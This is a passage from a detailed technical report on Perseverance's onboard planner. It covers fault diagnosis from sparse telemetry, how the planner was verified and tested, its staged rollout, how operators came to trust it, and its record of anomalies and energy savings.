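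The first calculation did contain a sign that the list of hypotheses might be incomplete. With only two hypotheses, the total chance of ten negatives was about 4.5%, so the engineers had seen a result that was unlikely under their model. They could not have learned this from the final percentages, which add up to 100% however badly all the hypotheses fit.

More passes would not show whether the detector is stuck, either. After 20 negatives, the chance of a stuck detector would be 89% if the engineers considered two hypotheses but only 7% if they considered three. A stuck detector and a region without plumes produce almost the same reports, so the engineers need a different kind of evidence.

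The engineers could run the detector on a stored image that contains a known plume. If it finds the plume, it isn't stuck. If it misses, the chance of a stuck detector rises from 5% to only 34%, since a working detector also misses one plume in ten. A miss on a second, unrelated image with a known plume would raise the chance to 84%. This test checks only the software. If the camera's gain were too low, the detector would still pass, so the engineers would also need to photograph something whose brightness they know.

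The calculation also treats the passes as independent. If a plume stays active or inactive for all ten passes, a working detector has about a 57% chance of reporting ten negatives, and the 22% in the first calculation drops below 2%. JPL's factor graph accounts for this dependence by linking the plume's state at each time to its state at the next.

### Signs that need less modelling

Engineers can find many hidden declines without a factor graph, provided they look at more than whether the day's activities succeeded.

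| Sign | Example | Other possible cause | What the spacecraft must send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | The same drive uses more charge each month | Colder weather or rougher ground | A few readings per activity |
| Margin used | An instrument finishes closer to its cutoff | Operators asked for more frames | Start and end times |
| Dropped activities | Optional work runs less often | Fuller plans or narrower windows | The status of each activity |
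| Test observation | The detector misses a known plume | An unlucky miss | A short result, or a whole image |

The differences in bandwidth can be large. If a time-stamped battery reading takes 8 bytes, readings at the start and end of 20 activities take 320 bytes, and a reading every minute takes about 12 kilobytes a day. A compressed image of 130 kilobytes would use as much bandwidth as 11 days of per-minute readings. Sending the detector's numerical score for each pass, instead of just "plume" or "no plume", would take only a few extra bytes. Scores that always fell slightly below the threshold would suggest that the threshold was too high. The spacecraft could also use a few more bytes to report the threshold in use, because JPL's plume model includes the possibility that the spacecraft never applied the one its operators sent.

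Trends work best when engineers compare activities done under similar conditions. If the planner moved a drive from the afternoon to the colder morning, heating will use more energy even if the heaters are in perfect condition. Engineers would need to compare drives at similar temperatures or correct for the difference.

Margin can hide a problem for a long time. If the battery normally ends the sol 12 percentage points above a cautious forecast, it could lose 10 of those points and still end above the forecast. An alarm that triggers only when the charge falls below the forecast would miss this, but a graph of the gap would show it shrinking.

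Counting dropped activities takes little effort, but it reveals a decline slowly. About 4% of the optional activities in Perseverance's plans do not run successfully. If that rate doubled, the team would expect to lose eight of the next 100 instead of four, but even at the old rate, it would lose eight or more about 5% of the time. After 300 activities, 24 losses instead of 12 would be much harder to attribute to chance. The team would still have to find the cause, since some of the losses could be what Hazelrig and colleagues call "nuisance" drops, which occur when nothing is wrong on the rover.

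Engineers can also compare data from different subsystems. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (2024) suggests checking the voltage of the solar panels against the spacecraft's estimated orientation. If the panels should be facing the Sun but the voltage is low, probably either a panel is faulty or the estimate is wrong. This check needs only a rough model and data that the spacecraft may already be sending.

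A spacecraft could plan its own tests to diagnose faults. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes a planner that chooses movements to tell apart faults that look alike, such as a weak thruster and a bad sensor, while limiting the risk of unsafe motion. On a free-floating spacecraft simulator and in computer simulations, the planner isolated faults faster than passive or short-sighted methods and avoided collisions more reliably. But such tests use observing time as well as bandwidth, and operators would have to recognise the test movements as deliberate.

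### Where the inference fails

Goal elaboration diagrams suit planners that explicitly try to achieve the goals people give them. Castano and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams can work poorly for planners that rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, because there may be no clear chain of cause and effect between a goal and a decision. Perseverance's planner is probably closer to this kind, since it may leave out an observation only because of its place in the queue.

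For such planners, Castano and colleagues suggest putting the flight code into the model as a "black box". This is more faithful to the planner but harder to interpret. Suppose the battery reading from 13:00 is missing and the planner dropped a film at that time. Engineers could rerun the planner with different charges and find that it drops the film only below 54%. They could then infer that the planner was using a figure below 54%, though the battery may have held more if its sensor was wrong. With several unknown states, they would need many more runs to cover the combinations.

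A wrong model can distort a diagnosis as much as a missing hypothesis can. In the first plume calculation, if plumes were visible on 10% of passes instead of 30%, the chance of a stuck detector after ten negatives would be 3%, not 22%. Nobody has observed Triton closely enough to be sure which rate is more accurate. Adding detail to a model does not always help, and *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* calls choosing the right level of detail an unsolved problem.

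Faults that nobody has listed are even harder to identify. If the camera points a few degrees off target, its pictures will contain no plumes, and the detector will correctly report none. Under the three-hypothesis model, each such pass would raise the probability that the region has no plumes. Engineers could add a "something else" hypothesis, but they would have to guess how often an unknown fault would produce a negative report.

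### What JPL and others have tried

JPL's project moved towards simpler methods. Its early work included the factor graph for the plume detector. By 2022, Verma and colleagues had built a Kalman filter for quantities such as battery charge, and hidden Markov models for states with distinct values, such as "working" and "failed". A Kalman filter predicts the next value from a model, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. A hidden Markov model updates the probability of each possible state as new event records arrive.

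The Kalman filter uses the same models as the planner, so engineers have less to build. The filter could also help to reveal a decline. If the planner's model predicts that a drive will use 10% of the battery and the measurements keep showing 12%, the filter will correct its estimate of the remaining charge downwards after every drive. But where a measurement is missing, the filter repeats any error in the planner's model.

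The scoring method that Bhamidipati and colleagues published in 2024 treats a flight as normal if it is "in family", meaning that it resembles the simulations, and as anomalous otherwise. They state that the method depends on the simulations adequately representing what could happen. It does not solve the masking problem, because a weak battery could still pass as normal if the simulations allowed for a wide range of charge levels. And a sensible response to an event that nobody had simulated would look like a fault.

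They tested the method only on simulated data. Rossi and colleagues had planned to use the project's tools in 2024 with the CADRE lunar rovers, a field campaign for JPL's snake-like EELS robot, and an autonomy testbed. CADRE's launch is planned for late 2026, according to Kanjumba. Until JPL reports results from a real spacecraft, there is no good estimate of how many hidden faults these methods would find, or how many sound decisions they would flag as faults. In 2023, Castano and colleagues still listed tools for reviewing event detection and fault recovery as future work. A plume detector would need both kinds of tools.

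Other researchers have focused on learning what normal telemetry looks like. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) applies this approach to four reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by changing speed. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. A network trained on normal telemetry usually reconstructs unusual telemetry poorly, so a large error suggests an anomaly. The software adds information about what each alert means so that operators can trace why it was raised. *Space AI* (2025), a survey, recommends that onboard software handle common, well-understood faults and pass ambiguous ones to people with more context.

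This approach needs no causal model of the planner, but the spacecraft's normal behavior changes whenever the planner has new goals or more freedom. A network trained on last year's telemetry might flag a new but sensible pattern of activity. If engineers keep retraining it on recent data to avoid those false alarms, it may learn to treat a slowly weakening battery as normal.

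## Testing a planner whose schedule is not fixed in advance

Engineers can test a timed sequence by running the same commands on a testbed before they send it. They can't do this with an onboard planner, because the rover may follow a schedule that did not exist when they sent the plan. They have to test the software that builds the schedule, and it could encounter far more situations than they have time to try.

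### Why testing the expected day is not enough

A planner could perfectly handle a day that goes as expected, when activities take about as long as predicted, the motors warm up on time and the battery holds the forecast charge, and still contain a serious error. For example, Gaines notes that the planner must be able to build a new schedule when some preheats have started and others have not. If an activity fails at 12:15 and all the heaters are due on at 12:20, the planner can still move every preheat, but if one heater came on at 12:10, the planner has to work around it. A small change in temperature can change when a heater comes on, and so make the planner use a different part of its code.

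The number of possible days also grows quickly with the number of scheduling cycles. Perseverance's planner averages about 16 cycles per sol. If each cycle had only two possible outcomes, there would be 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible days. JPL's main software simulator runs up to eight times faster than real time. At top speed, it simulates one sol in about three hours, so a single copy would need 23 years to run them all. Many of those days would be nearly identical, but real cycles can also have more than two outcomes.

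Engineers have several ways to look for errors without running every possible day:

| Method | What engineers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario test | Run a realistic plan from start to finish | It may never trigger a rare behaviour |
| Random variation | Repeat a scenario with different durations, temperatures or faults | It covers only the ranges they choose |
| Capability test | Create the conditions for one behaviour and check the result | It can miss errors that need several behaviours at once |
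| Analysis of the algorithm | Work out from the design how much computing it needs and whether it always stops | The code may not match the design |
| Formal proof | Show that a property holds in every state of a mathematical model | The model may be wrong or too large to search |

Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, points out that testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove that software has none. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of error, but only in what engineers have modelled correctly. Before Deep Space 1's Remote Agent flew, engineers checked its executive with SPIN, a program that searches the possible states of a software model, and found several timing bugs between processes. The executive still stalled in flight because two processes were waiting for each other.

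Chien gives four reasons why space missions rarely go further. Engineers need exact specifications of the software and the property they want to prove, and these can also contain mistakes. The mixture of time, geometry and resources in a spacecraft plan is hard to express in a formal language. The search may take too much computing, and few people have the expertise to set it up. For Perseverance's planner, the only formal methods he lists are static analysers, which inspect code without running it. They can find programming errors such as misuse of memory, but they can't check whether a heating decision makes sense.

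### How engineers tested Earth Observing-1 and IPEX

The EO-1 team built its tests around one typical scenario. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004) calculated in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* that testing every combination of conditions would take 2³⁶ tests, or over 68 billion, even if each condition had only a normal and a failed value. Each test took a few hours on average.

In the typical scenario, the satellite turned towards its targets, took about five images, sent them to Earth and cleared its recorder. The team first tested this scenario unchanged, then varied the conditions at random, mostly within normal limits but sometimes far outside them. For instance, an image that normally lasted 8 seconds could last 60. In a third set of tests, the simulator also changed conditions during the run and could introduce a fault at any moment.

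Each test covered seven days, and the team simulated more than six years of operations in six months. The team cleared a new version for flight only after it had run without an identified failure for a simulated year on ordinary workstations, a month on computers with the flight operating system and a week on the flight testbeds. If the 52 tests in the simulated year were a random sample of real weeks, passing all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6% per week. A week on a flight testbed gives almost no information about the failure rate, but it can reveal timing problems that would not appear on a workstation.

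The team had little time, so it concentrated on safety and accepted that the satellite might miss some images. It wrote a separate program to check the final commands for safety violations. The team built this program without reference to the planner's models so that an error in those models would not automatically appear in the program too.

Some of the checks in EO-1's executive were less independent, because software generated them from the planner's model. In a code sample that Cichy and colleagues print, the model and the check generated from it both require an instrument cover to be closed, but a comment says it must be open. The comment may be the mistake, but if the model were wrong, the check would not have caught the error.

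IPEX's engineers followed the same process with a much simpler satellite. It did not actively control where it pointed, and its flight computer ran Linux. Chien reports that tests on a workstation were therefore very close to flight conditions.

### Why Perseverance's team tested one capability at a time

EO-1's work was so repetitive that variations on one scenario could cover much of it. Perseverance has no typical day, because a sol may involve driving, remote science, close-up work with the arm or sampling. Reich and Chien judged that scenarios alone would not be enough to test a more complex vehicle with less predictable activities and surroundings. The team therefore made capability tests its main method and used whole-sol scenarios as a second check.

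The capabilities included starting a new plan, managing energy and equipment, heating, sleeping and responding to fault protection. Engineers grouped test cases into "verification activities", each providing evidence for particular requirements. After reviewers discussed the proposed tests, engineers tried them in a quick simulator and then ran the official versions. They checked the results for anything unexplained before presenting them at a second review.

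Parjan and Gaines describe one test based on how the team structures drives. An engineer sent a command that made activity A fail. The planner dropped C, which depended on A succeeding, but still ran the later activities D and E, as the team intended. In an ordinary scenario, engineers might have waited a long time for A to fail at the right moment.

The team used four test venues:

| Venue | What is real | Main use |
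|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Developing tests quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most official tests |
| Mission System Testbed | The flight software and flight computer | Computing speed, and heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Real driving, imaging and arm work |

Heating needed special treatment at every level of simulation. Engineers replaced temperature readings with artificial daily cycles and warm-up curves, and changed the heating tables to force particular decisions. They also had to check that a second computer correctly took over heating when the main one went to sleep.

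Testing began in October 2021, and most of the work on the first release took place in spring 2022, while the rover was still using master sequences. The team had about 500 sols of ordinary operations to draw on, by Reich and Chien's count. Engineers converted plans from sols 100 to 600 into inputs for the planner and used the rover's telemetry to make the simulations realistic. For sols 385 to 410, a period of long drives, they also compared how far the rover would have driven with master sequences and with the planner.

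Reich and Chien report these totals as of February 2025:

| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Verification activities completed | 35 |
| Test cases completed | 182 |
| Requirements and software guidance items passed | 139 |
| Problem reports opened during testing | 59 |
| Anomalies attributed to the planner in flight | 6 |

Parjan and Gaines had earlier counted 32 verification activities and 154 requirements for the first release alone. The later total of 139 is lower, so the two sources probably group requirements differently.

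The 59 problem reports are better evidence that the test campaign was useful than the 139 passes, because engineers could deal with those problems before the planner controlled the rover. The reports do not show what share of the planner's errors the tests found.

### Proving that the scheduler stops

Engineers can answer some questions about a planner without running it. Reich and Chien give a formula for how the computing work grows with the number of activities, *n*. It has the form *an* + *bn*² + *cn*³. The last term dominates when there are many activities, and its factor simplifies to:

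*c* = 8 + 128(1 + *p*)³

Here *p* represents preheats, and *c* rises from 136 when *p* is 0 to 1,032 when *p* is 1. Heating can therefore make the largest term more than seven times as large, which helps explain why heating took so much of the designers' attention.

The analysis also led the team to replace part of the algorithm. Because the length of a preheat depends on when it starts, an early design searched for the right start time by successive approximation. The team instead inverted the heating table so that the planner could look up the required start time from the time the motors had to be ready. The look-up takes a fixed amount of time, so it cannot run forever.

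The proof that the whole scheduler stops is similar. The scheduler considers a finite number of activities, checks a finite number of time intervals and timelines for each one, and never revisits an earlier placement, so it must eventually finish.

An algorithm that eventually produces a schedule could still be too late for the rover's 60-second commit window, and a programming error could break a sound algorithm. The team therefore ran speed tests on the real flight computer. In the first year on Mars, the planner took eight seconds on average to produce the first schedule for a plan, according to Gaines.

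### Features that cost too much to test

Perseverance's team estimated how much testing each competing algorithm would need before choosing between them. The testing effort was a reason not to use a commit window of variable length, even though Chi, Chien and colleagues (2020) found that better predictions of computing time would let the rover run a larger share of activities. Engineers would have had to test every way the prediction could be wrong, including cases where the window closed before the new schedule was ready.

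Engineers sometimes moved postponed features to an earlier release. They had postponed the hopper, the waiting list for activities that the planner has not yet considered, to the second release, but system tests showed that plans covering several sols needed more activities than expected. The team therefore moved the hopper to the first release and tested it. One test confirmed that communication windows did not use up places meant for operators' activities.

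Operators can make mistakes when working around a missing feature, so a fair estimate should weigh those mistakes against the errors the feature could cause in flight.

### Dropping the Monte Carlo tests

The team also dropped formal Monte Carlo testing, which would have run the planner through many randomly varied days to look for errors. Reich and Chien explain that real plans and flight data had replaced it, but that the testing "would have been critical at landing".

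Real data include connections between conditions that a simulation's designers might overlook, such as a cold morning that affects both the battery and the length of a drive. But 500 sols cover only about three-quarters of a Martian year and may not include rare events. An event with a 0.1% chance of happening on any sol has only a 39% chance of happening at least once in 500 sols.

The old plans were also written for fixed start times. Engineers could convert them, but the converted plans could not show how people would set time windows once the rover could use them. The team reduced these gaps by creating unusual temperatures and failures in its capability tests.

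Monte Carlo tests might not have found every flaw. In the planner's first year, the rover rejected a plan file after an unusual activation through a relay orbiter exposed a flaw. Randomly varying temperatures and durations would not have revealed it, and engineers would have had to think of varying how the plan reached the rover and took effect.

Dropping these tests was reasonable for Perseverance because the team had a large set of real plans and could return to master sequences if the planner performed poorly. A first-of-its-kind mission has no such data. The proposed Europa Lander would last about 30 days, so its team could not take 500 sols to learn how the lander's activities behaved before turning the planner on. The team would need to vary conditions widely in simulation before launch or during the journey, while it could still change the software.

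### What operators still have to catch

In a talk in October 2026, Chien said that Perseverance's planner had to both achieve the mission's objectives and protect the rover. The tests give stronger evidence that the rover will be protected, because engineers can state many safety limits exactly and the rover has other protections if the planner breaks one. Engineers can't list every schedule that scientists would consider a good use of the day.

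Some errors will remain even in well-tested software. Chien cites rates of 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code for the space shuttle's avionics, 0.2 at leading software companies and 1.4 in a broader survey. At these rates, the planner's approximately 45,000 lines would contain about 5, 9 and 63 remaining defects. Gaines counts five flight anomalies involving flaws in the planner's software during its first year. That would match the shuttle's rate if each anomaly came from a different flaw and no others remained, but new kinds of plan could still expose more flaws.

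A test can also confirm that a planner follows its specification when the result would surprise operators. In one of Parjan and Gaines's tests, activity B could run only if activity X was not in the schedule. X did not exist in the plan, and the software treats any condition about a missing activity as false, so it left B out, although most people would assume that B could run. If an operator typed the wrong identifier, the same rule could remove a useful activity, and only a check of the plan would catch the mistake before uplink.

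### Testing software that learns from examples

Learned software is harder to test against requirements, because nobody can write down the correct answer for every image. IPEX carried a classifier that sorted parts of an image into clear ground, cloud, haze and space. Chien and colleagues trained it on four hand-labelled pictures taken from a balloon. It was more than 95% accurate on two example images from orbit, but as they expected, it failed on dark terrain and on images with strong glare from the Sun.

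A planner that is working correctly can still make a bad decision if it relies on a wrong classification. IPEX's planner could save time by not processing images of empty space, so if software misclassified dark ground as space, the planner could leave a useful image unprocessed. Engineers therefore need to test how the planner responds to wrong classifications as well as right ones.

Another approach is to check what a learned system proposes before the spacecraft acts on it. Advanced Space, which operates the small lunar spacecraft CAPSTONE, used an onboard neural network to design a manoeuvre, and a separate safety check validated it. An earlier attempt had failed because of a software problem, which unintentionally tested the error handling. The two experiments showed that the network and the check could run in space, but not how often the check would stop a bad manoeuvre. Engineers could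 measure that on the ground by giving the check many deliberately faulty manoeuvres, including some with errors its designers had not anticipated.

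## Introducing onboard planning and earning operators' trust

Testing removes some of a planner's errors, but operators still have to decide how far to rely on the planner. Those who rely on it too little may set time windows so narrow that the rover has nothing left to decide, while those who rely on it too much may stop checking the plans that most need checking. Castano and colleagues call trust one of the most significant barriers to full adoption of onboard autonomy. On Perseverance, Connell and colleagues found that earning trust and getting agreement on the new process were often harder than developing the software.

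### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study how people work with machines usually treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, but they can observe reliance directly, for example when an operator widens a time window from ten minutes to three hours.

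Trust and reliance often, but not always, rise and fall together. An operator may distrust the planner but use it anyway because the mission has adopted it. Another may trust it completely but still fix an observation's start time because the angle of the Sun matters.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that people rely on the system where it is reliable and check it where it isn't. Over-reliance means using the system for things it can't do well, and under-reliance means not using it where it would help. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely trust varies with differences in capability. Suppose an observation runs on 95% of normal sols but only 60% of cold ones, and one sol in seven is cold, so it runs on 90% of sols overall. An operator who always expects a 90% chance is right on average but far too confident on cold sols.

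Experience does not necessarily correct this. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments in which people supervised automation while doing other work. Experts as well as beginners missed its failures, and practice alone did not prevent this. Complacency is likely when busy experts use a planner that usually works, as Perseverance's operators do.

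### Rehearsals on Earth and trials on Mars

JPL originally wanted to use the planner within 90 days of landing. It paused the project in April 2020 and resumed it in May 2022, though testing of the flight software had begun in October 2021. The planner took over more than two and a half years after landing. By then, operators knew the rover well and could compare it with the system they had used every day.

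They had also had time to get used to constraints, which the planning tool had accepted since the start of the mission. Hazelrig and colleagues recall that trainers often taught people one way to do a job and told them they would later do it differently.

Waldram lists the rollout's main priorities as making the system easy to operate and gaining support from the whole project. A working group reviewed everything the team could do with master sequences to find any jobs the new system could not handle. If any remained, the team would have had to keep using both systems regularly, which would have required more training and increased the risk of sending the wrong commands.

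The first large rehearsals used a nearly identical rover on Earth. In July 2022 the team planned and ran a sol of remote science. In November it also planned several days ahead, ran a self-guided drive and held a second planning session based on the results.

Scientists also worried that the team would spend its time debugging a "shiny & new" system at the expense of science, according to *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024). From February to May 2023, the planner's developers met the instrument teams every week to work through the changes. One reason they gave for the changes was that the rover's power source was declining, so saving energy would matter more each year.

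Trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023. In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities, which moved no hardware. It built a schedule, started activities early and late, and stopped one that ran too long. The team also checked that it could deactivate a plan. The second trial still used dummy activities but added communication windows, sleep and heating, some of it while the main computer was off. In the third, the planner ran real science and engineering activities for a whole sol.

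Engineers had prepared all three plans well in advance, so the trials could confirm that the software worked on the real rover, but not that a team could write a good plan during an ordinary shift. Operators practised that in tabletop exercises without the flight software. In July, more than 150 people took a course of seven live sessions, with over ten hours of material on planning, reviewing data and handling anomalies.

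From 2 to 14 August, the team held a full readiness test with realistic staffing, deadlines and procedures. Waldram notes that Mars teams at JPL have rarely, if ever, attempted such a test while also running a rover. People had to take part on days when they were not planning for Mars. The team fully met every objective except keeping hardware warm during the handover from one plan to the next, which it partly met.

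Constraint-based planning began on 25 August, and the planner took over on 5 October. In the six weeks between, operators wrote constraints for real plans while people on Earth still set the final times. If a plan went wrong then, the team could look for a mistake in the constraints without also having to check what the planner had done.

### Keeping the order first, then loosening it

In the first release, activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but they stayed in order. Waldram compares this to an accordion. Connell and colleagues judged the ground software that enforced these limits worth writing because it helped build trust and allowed testing in stages.

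Fixing the order also let operators spot a problem without understanding the scheduling algorithm. If the drive ran before the remote science, something had gone wrong. Once the planner could swap activities, that order might be normal.

The rover already saved energy under the first release, but tight constraints stopped it from using much of what the planner could do. After the planner took over, the team's main long-term aim for the system was therefore to remove those constraints. The second release allowed reordering, optional activities and longer drives. Engineers tested its features while operators were using the first release, and Hazelrig and colleagues report that the last of the capabilities the operations side wanted were available by May 2024.

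JPL had planned a third release, which would have let the rover pause an activity for a relay pass and resume it afterwards. The team decided that the second release already saved enough time and energy for the mission's objectives. Stopping there also meant that operators didn't have to learn another change in the rover's behaviour.

Hazelrig and colleagues think operations staff can absorb only so much change at once. A seminar was enough to teach a simple concept, but a complex one also needed tools to reduce the work. The leaders of the operations teams needed time to see for themselves how the scheduling behaved before people could trust it fully. This is the developers' impression, and they made no comparison with a faster rollout, but it fits the sequence they chose.

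### A specialist for six months, or permanently

For about the first six months, a planner specialist called the OBP Chair joined each shift. The Chair could explain why an activity had moved, which helped colleagues whose training had not covered every case. The role was always meant to be temporary.

At Perseverance's average rate of nearly four plans a week, the team had roughly 100 plans to learn from during six months with an expert present. The Neptune team in JPL's design study would have far fewer chances to learn. It would prepare for a flyby and wait for the data, and conditions might be different at the next flyby.

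JPL proposes a permanent role for such missions, called the autonomy engineer. This person would know both ordinary spacecraft operations and the onboard planner, and would explain the planner's behaviour in terms that colleagues already use. Castano and colleagues would also have the autonomy engineer oversee how different teams' changes are merged into one plan and take responsibility for the autonomy's overall behaviour. Specialists in power or communications would remain responsible for their own subsystems.

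In 2023, Rossi and colleagues recommended that the Neptune project have an autonomy engineer help both to write the plan and to review the returned data. Someone reviewing a dropped observation needs to know how the planner works and what the team intended with the plan. An engineer who saw only the returned data might explain the schedule correctly without noticing that it had defeated the purpose of the request.

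The mock-up studies behind this proposal suggested that the role helped a great deal, but they do not show how well a mission would work without it. A permanent expert could also encourage a different kind of over-reliance, in which colleagues accept the expert's opinion and stop examining the plan themselves.

Perseverance's experience shows that a team can spread the specialist's duties among other roles, at least when it plans several times a week and gives the planner little latitude. But the team can lose the knowledge those duties require when people leave. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that 25 people left the rover's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, reducing its size by 53.2%. Because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40% of them.

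As of March 2025, several of the planner's developers and testers were still on the mission, although development had finished. Hazelrig and colleagues considered the team lucky to have kept them. Newcomers can watch recordings of the 2023 training, but they did not see the planner earn its reputation under tight restrictions. They may trust it because everyone around them does, which does little to help them recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

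### When the team would go back

Before relying on the planner, the team listed what might make them return to master sequences. Hazelrig and colleagues reproduce the list, part of which was questions with provisional answers.

| Concern | What the team would look for | Response |
|---|---|---|
| First day | A shift of up to 10 hours | Accept it if the problems look temporary |
| Later shifts | 8 to 8.5 hours for one sol, or at least 9 for several | Reassess if several one-sol plans in a row take that long |
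| Weekend | Problems still open by Thursday | Decide whether to use the planner for Friday's three-sol plan |
| Workarounds | Too many across a shift | Consider going back |
| Command checks | A simulator problem that leaves commands open to error | Consider going back |
| Heating on the rover | Almost any strange behaviour | Probably go back |

To judge the workarounds, the team multiplied each one's complexity by how long people would need it, then added up the products for each role and for the whole shift. On a complexity scale of 1 to 3, for example, a difficult workaround that lasted two weeks would count as much as an easy one that lasted six. The team could use the totals to see when many minor workarounds had together become a serious burden, even if none of them justified going back by itself.

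Most of these criteria concern people's workload, which makes sense because a planner that made every shift two hours longer could wear out the team without ever endangering the rover. Writing the limits in advance also made it harder to excuse repeated long shifts.

The heating criterion is harder to interpret. The team's anomaly reports show that it did have heating problems, but it did not go back. Engineers may have learned that these problems led to lost activities but did not threaten the rover, in which case carrying on was a reasonable change of mind. Or they may have become used to behaviour they would once have found unacceptable. The published accounts do not explain how the team applied the criterion, so it is unclear which happened.

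Going back to the old system is useful only if people still know how to run it. The team practised switching in both directions on 10 August 2023, and it still uses master sequences for software updates and recovery from safe mode. These jobs maintain some of the skills, but they are a poor substitute for planning an ordinary sol, especially for people who joined after the change.

### The record so far

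The team tried to collect a rock sample with the planner on sol 942, eight sols after the planner took over. Sceptics had said the team would never use it for sampling, which they considered too complex and risky. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues) reports that fault protection for position sensors stopped that attempt and another on sol 947. Each time, the planner cancelled the heating and awake time for the remaining work, saving about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40% of the battery's charge.

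The third attempt succeeded in a three-sol plan that began on sol 949, and the rover also had enough time and energy for a drive of more than 300 metres. Verma and colleagues estimate that with master sequences the team would have needed a sol for recharging and three more weekday planning cycles to reach the same point. This is only one case, but the saving clearly came from cancelling the heating, which a master sequence could not have done in this way.

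The record has grown steadily since then.

| Date | Plans | Sols | Activities people requested | Distance driven | Rock cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 7,810 | 13 km | 4 |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 11,864 | 17.4 km | 8 |
| December 2025 | Over 400 | Over 700 | Over 12,000 | Over 20 km | More than 10 |

The first row comes from Waldram, the second from Chien, and the third from the abstract of Chien's October 2026 talk. By September 2025, the team had used master sequences around solar conjunction and for a flight software update, but had never gone back to them for ordinary planning.

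The totals mostly show that the planner remained in use. The rover completed about 18 requested activities per sol up to January 2025 and about the same from then until September. Activities vary too much in size for this rate to measure productivity, but it provides no evidence that people fit more activities into each sol as they gained experience.

One of the cores came from the rock Cheyava Falls, in which NASA has reported potential signs of ancient microbial life. The rover took that sample under the planner's control on sol 1215. This is some reassurance for scientists who feared the planner would hinder their work, although the team might well have collected the same sample with master sequences.

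### How long planning takes

In March 2025, Waldram gave the average planning time as 6.5 hours, while Hazelrig and colleagues gave less than six hours for one-sol plans. Waldram does not limit his figure to one-sol plans, so it probably includes plans for several sols, which take longer to prepare. For example, if two-thirds of plans took 5.9 hours and the rest took 7.7, the average would be 6.5.

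The figures may also cover different periods. Moffi and colleagues had already reported 6.5 hours in December 2024. Hazelrig and colleagues found that planning had become about an hour faster since the rollout, so an average that included the early months would be higher than a recent one. Both figures are still above the five hours that Perseverance's designers wanted.

The planner was not the only cause of the extra speed, because operators also gained practice and developers fixed the ground tools during the same period. The planner may have helped by making precise timing less important, but nobody has published a breakdown of how each change contributed to the hour saved.

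### What the anomaly reports show

The 25 anomaly reports that Waldram counts up to March 2025 include problems with anything that had changed in operations. They made up about 16% of the mission's reports since October 2023, and none made the team stop using the planner. Six involved activities that failed:

| Cause | Share of the six reports |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the heating data or related procedures | 3.5 |
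| Flaws in the planner's flight software | 1.5 |
| A problem in how the team used a ground tool | 1 |

The counts include halves because one failure had more than one cause. Other reports involved inconsistent power models, wrong rules about parallel activities, and behaviour that people were still learning to expect.

Heating problems were common partly because engineers had to prepare new data for the planner with new scripts. The scripts did not catch every mistake, so people had to check the results by hand, and they sometimes missed errors. An operator who blamed the planner for every heating failure would therefore trust the wrong part of the system, because the planner might have correctly followed a table that needed more checking.

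By November 2024, Moffi and colleagues had counted 19 reports after 204 plans, or about nine per 100 plans. The next 53 plans brought six more, or about 11 per 100, for a total of 25 reports after 257 plans. These numbers are too small to show that problems were becoming more frequent, but they do not support the idea that problems had nearly disappeared. The number of reports also depends on how readily people file them, and a team that trusts a system too much may file fewer.

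### Savings that people could not always use

During its first year, the planner saved about 10% of the electricity the rover's power source produced, mainly by reducing heating and time spent awake. The rover put only about half of this to use. The battery was often nearly full, so the planner disposed of the rest by keeping the rover awake. Verma and colleagues calculate that the unused half was more than twice the energy the rover spent on driving that year.

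Much of the waste came from cautious forecasts on the ground. Operators regularly planned for the battery to fall close to its minimum charge, but it never came within 12 percentage points of that minimum. That margin was enough energy for almost two hours of driving, or more than 200 metres. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery above 90%.

Even operators who trusted the planner completely would have to keep their plans within the energy forecast. Asking for less than the rover could do is therefore not necessarily a sign of under-reliance, although it looks like one. A better power model could let operators use the spare energy, but better training would not.

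The planner let the rover start driving earlier and stop later, which added nearly 800 metres between October 2023 and September 2024. The rover drove less than 10 kilometres in that time, so the planner accounted for at least 8% of the distance. It might have added more on easier ground. For about two months, the terrain was too difficult for the self-driving software, and people had to plan short drives by hand.

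The planner also prevented some failures. Under master sequences, hardware that was still too cold at its scheduled start caused eight faults between sols 142 and 777. On sol 1250, near the coldest time of year, part of the robotic arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than expected from the models or past experience. The planner waited, then completed both the arm work and a later drive, which saved the team two planning cycles of recovery.

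### What still strained trust

What happened on Sol 1250 is a good reason to trust the planner to cope with slow heating, but not to trust the heating forecast. Operators need to judge the two separately, because a drive that can safely start half an hour late may need no extra attention, while an observation with a ten-minute window needs a careful check of the forecast.

The heating rules also have exceptions that make the rover's behaviour harder to learn. Switching the sample-handling arm's heater on and off puts extra load on the arm, which can disturb its force readings or damage it. The team therefore keeps the rover awake through several activities during which the planner would normally let it sleep. This would puzzle someone who has just learned that the planner saves energy wherever it can.

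Power forecasts, which still came from three conflicting models, cause a different problem. If operators repeatedly see the battery finish well above the forecast, they will learn to discount low-charge warnings. They will usually be right, but as the power source weakens, or after a run of cold sols, this habit could lead them to count on energy the rover doesn't have.

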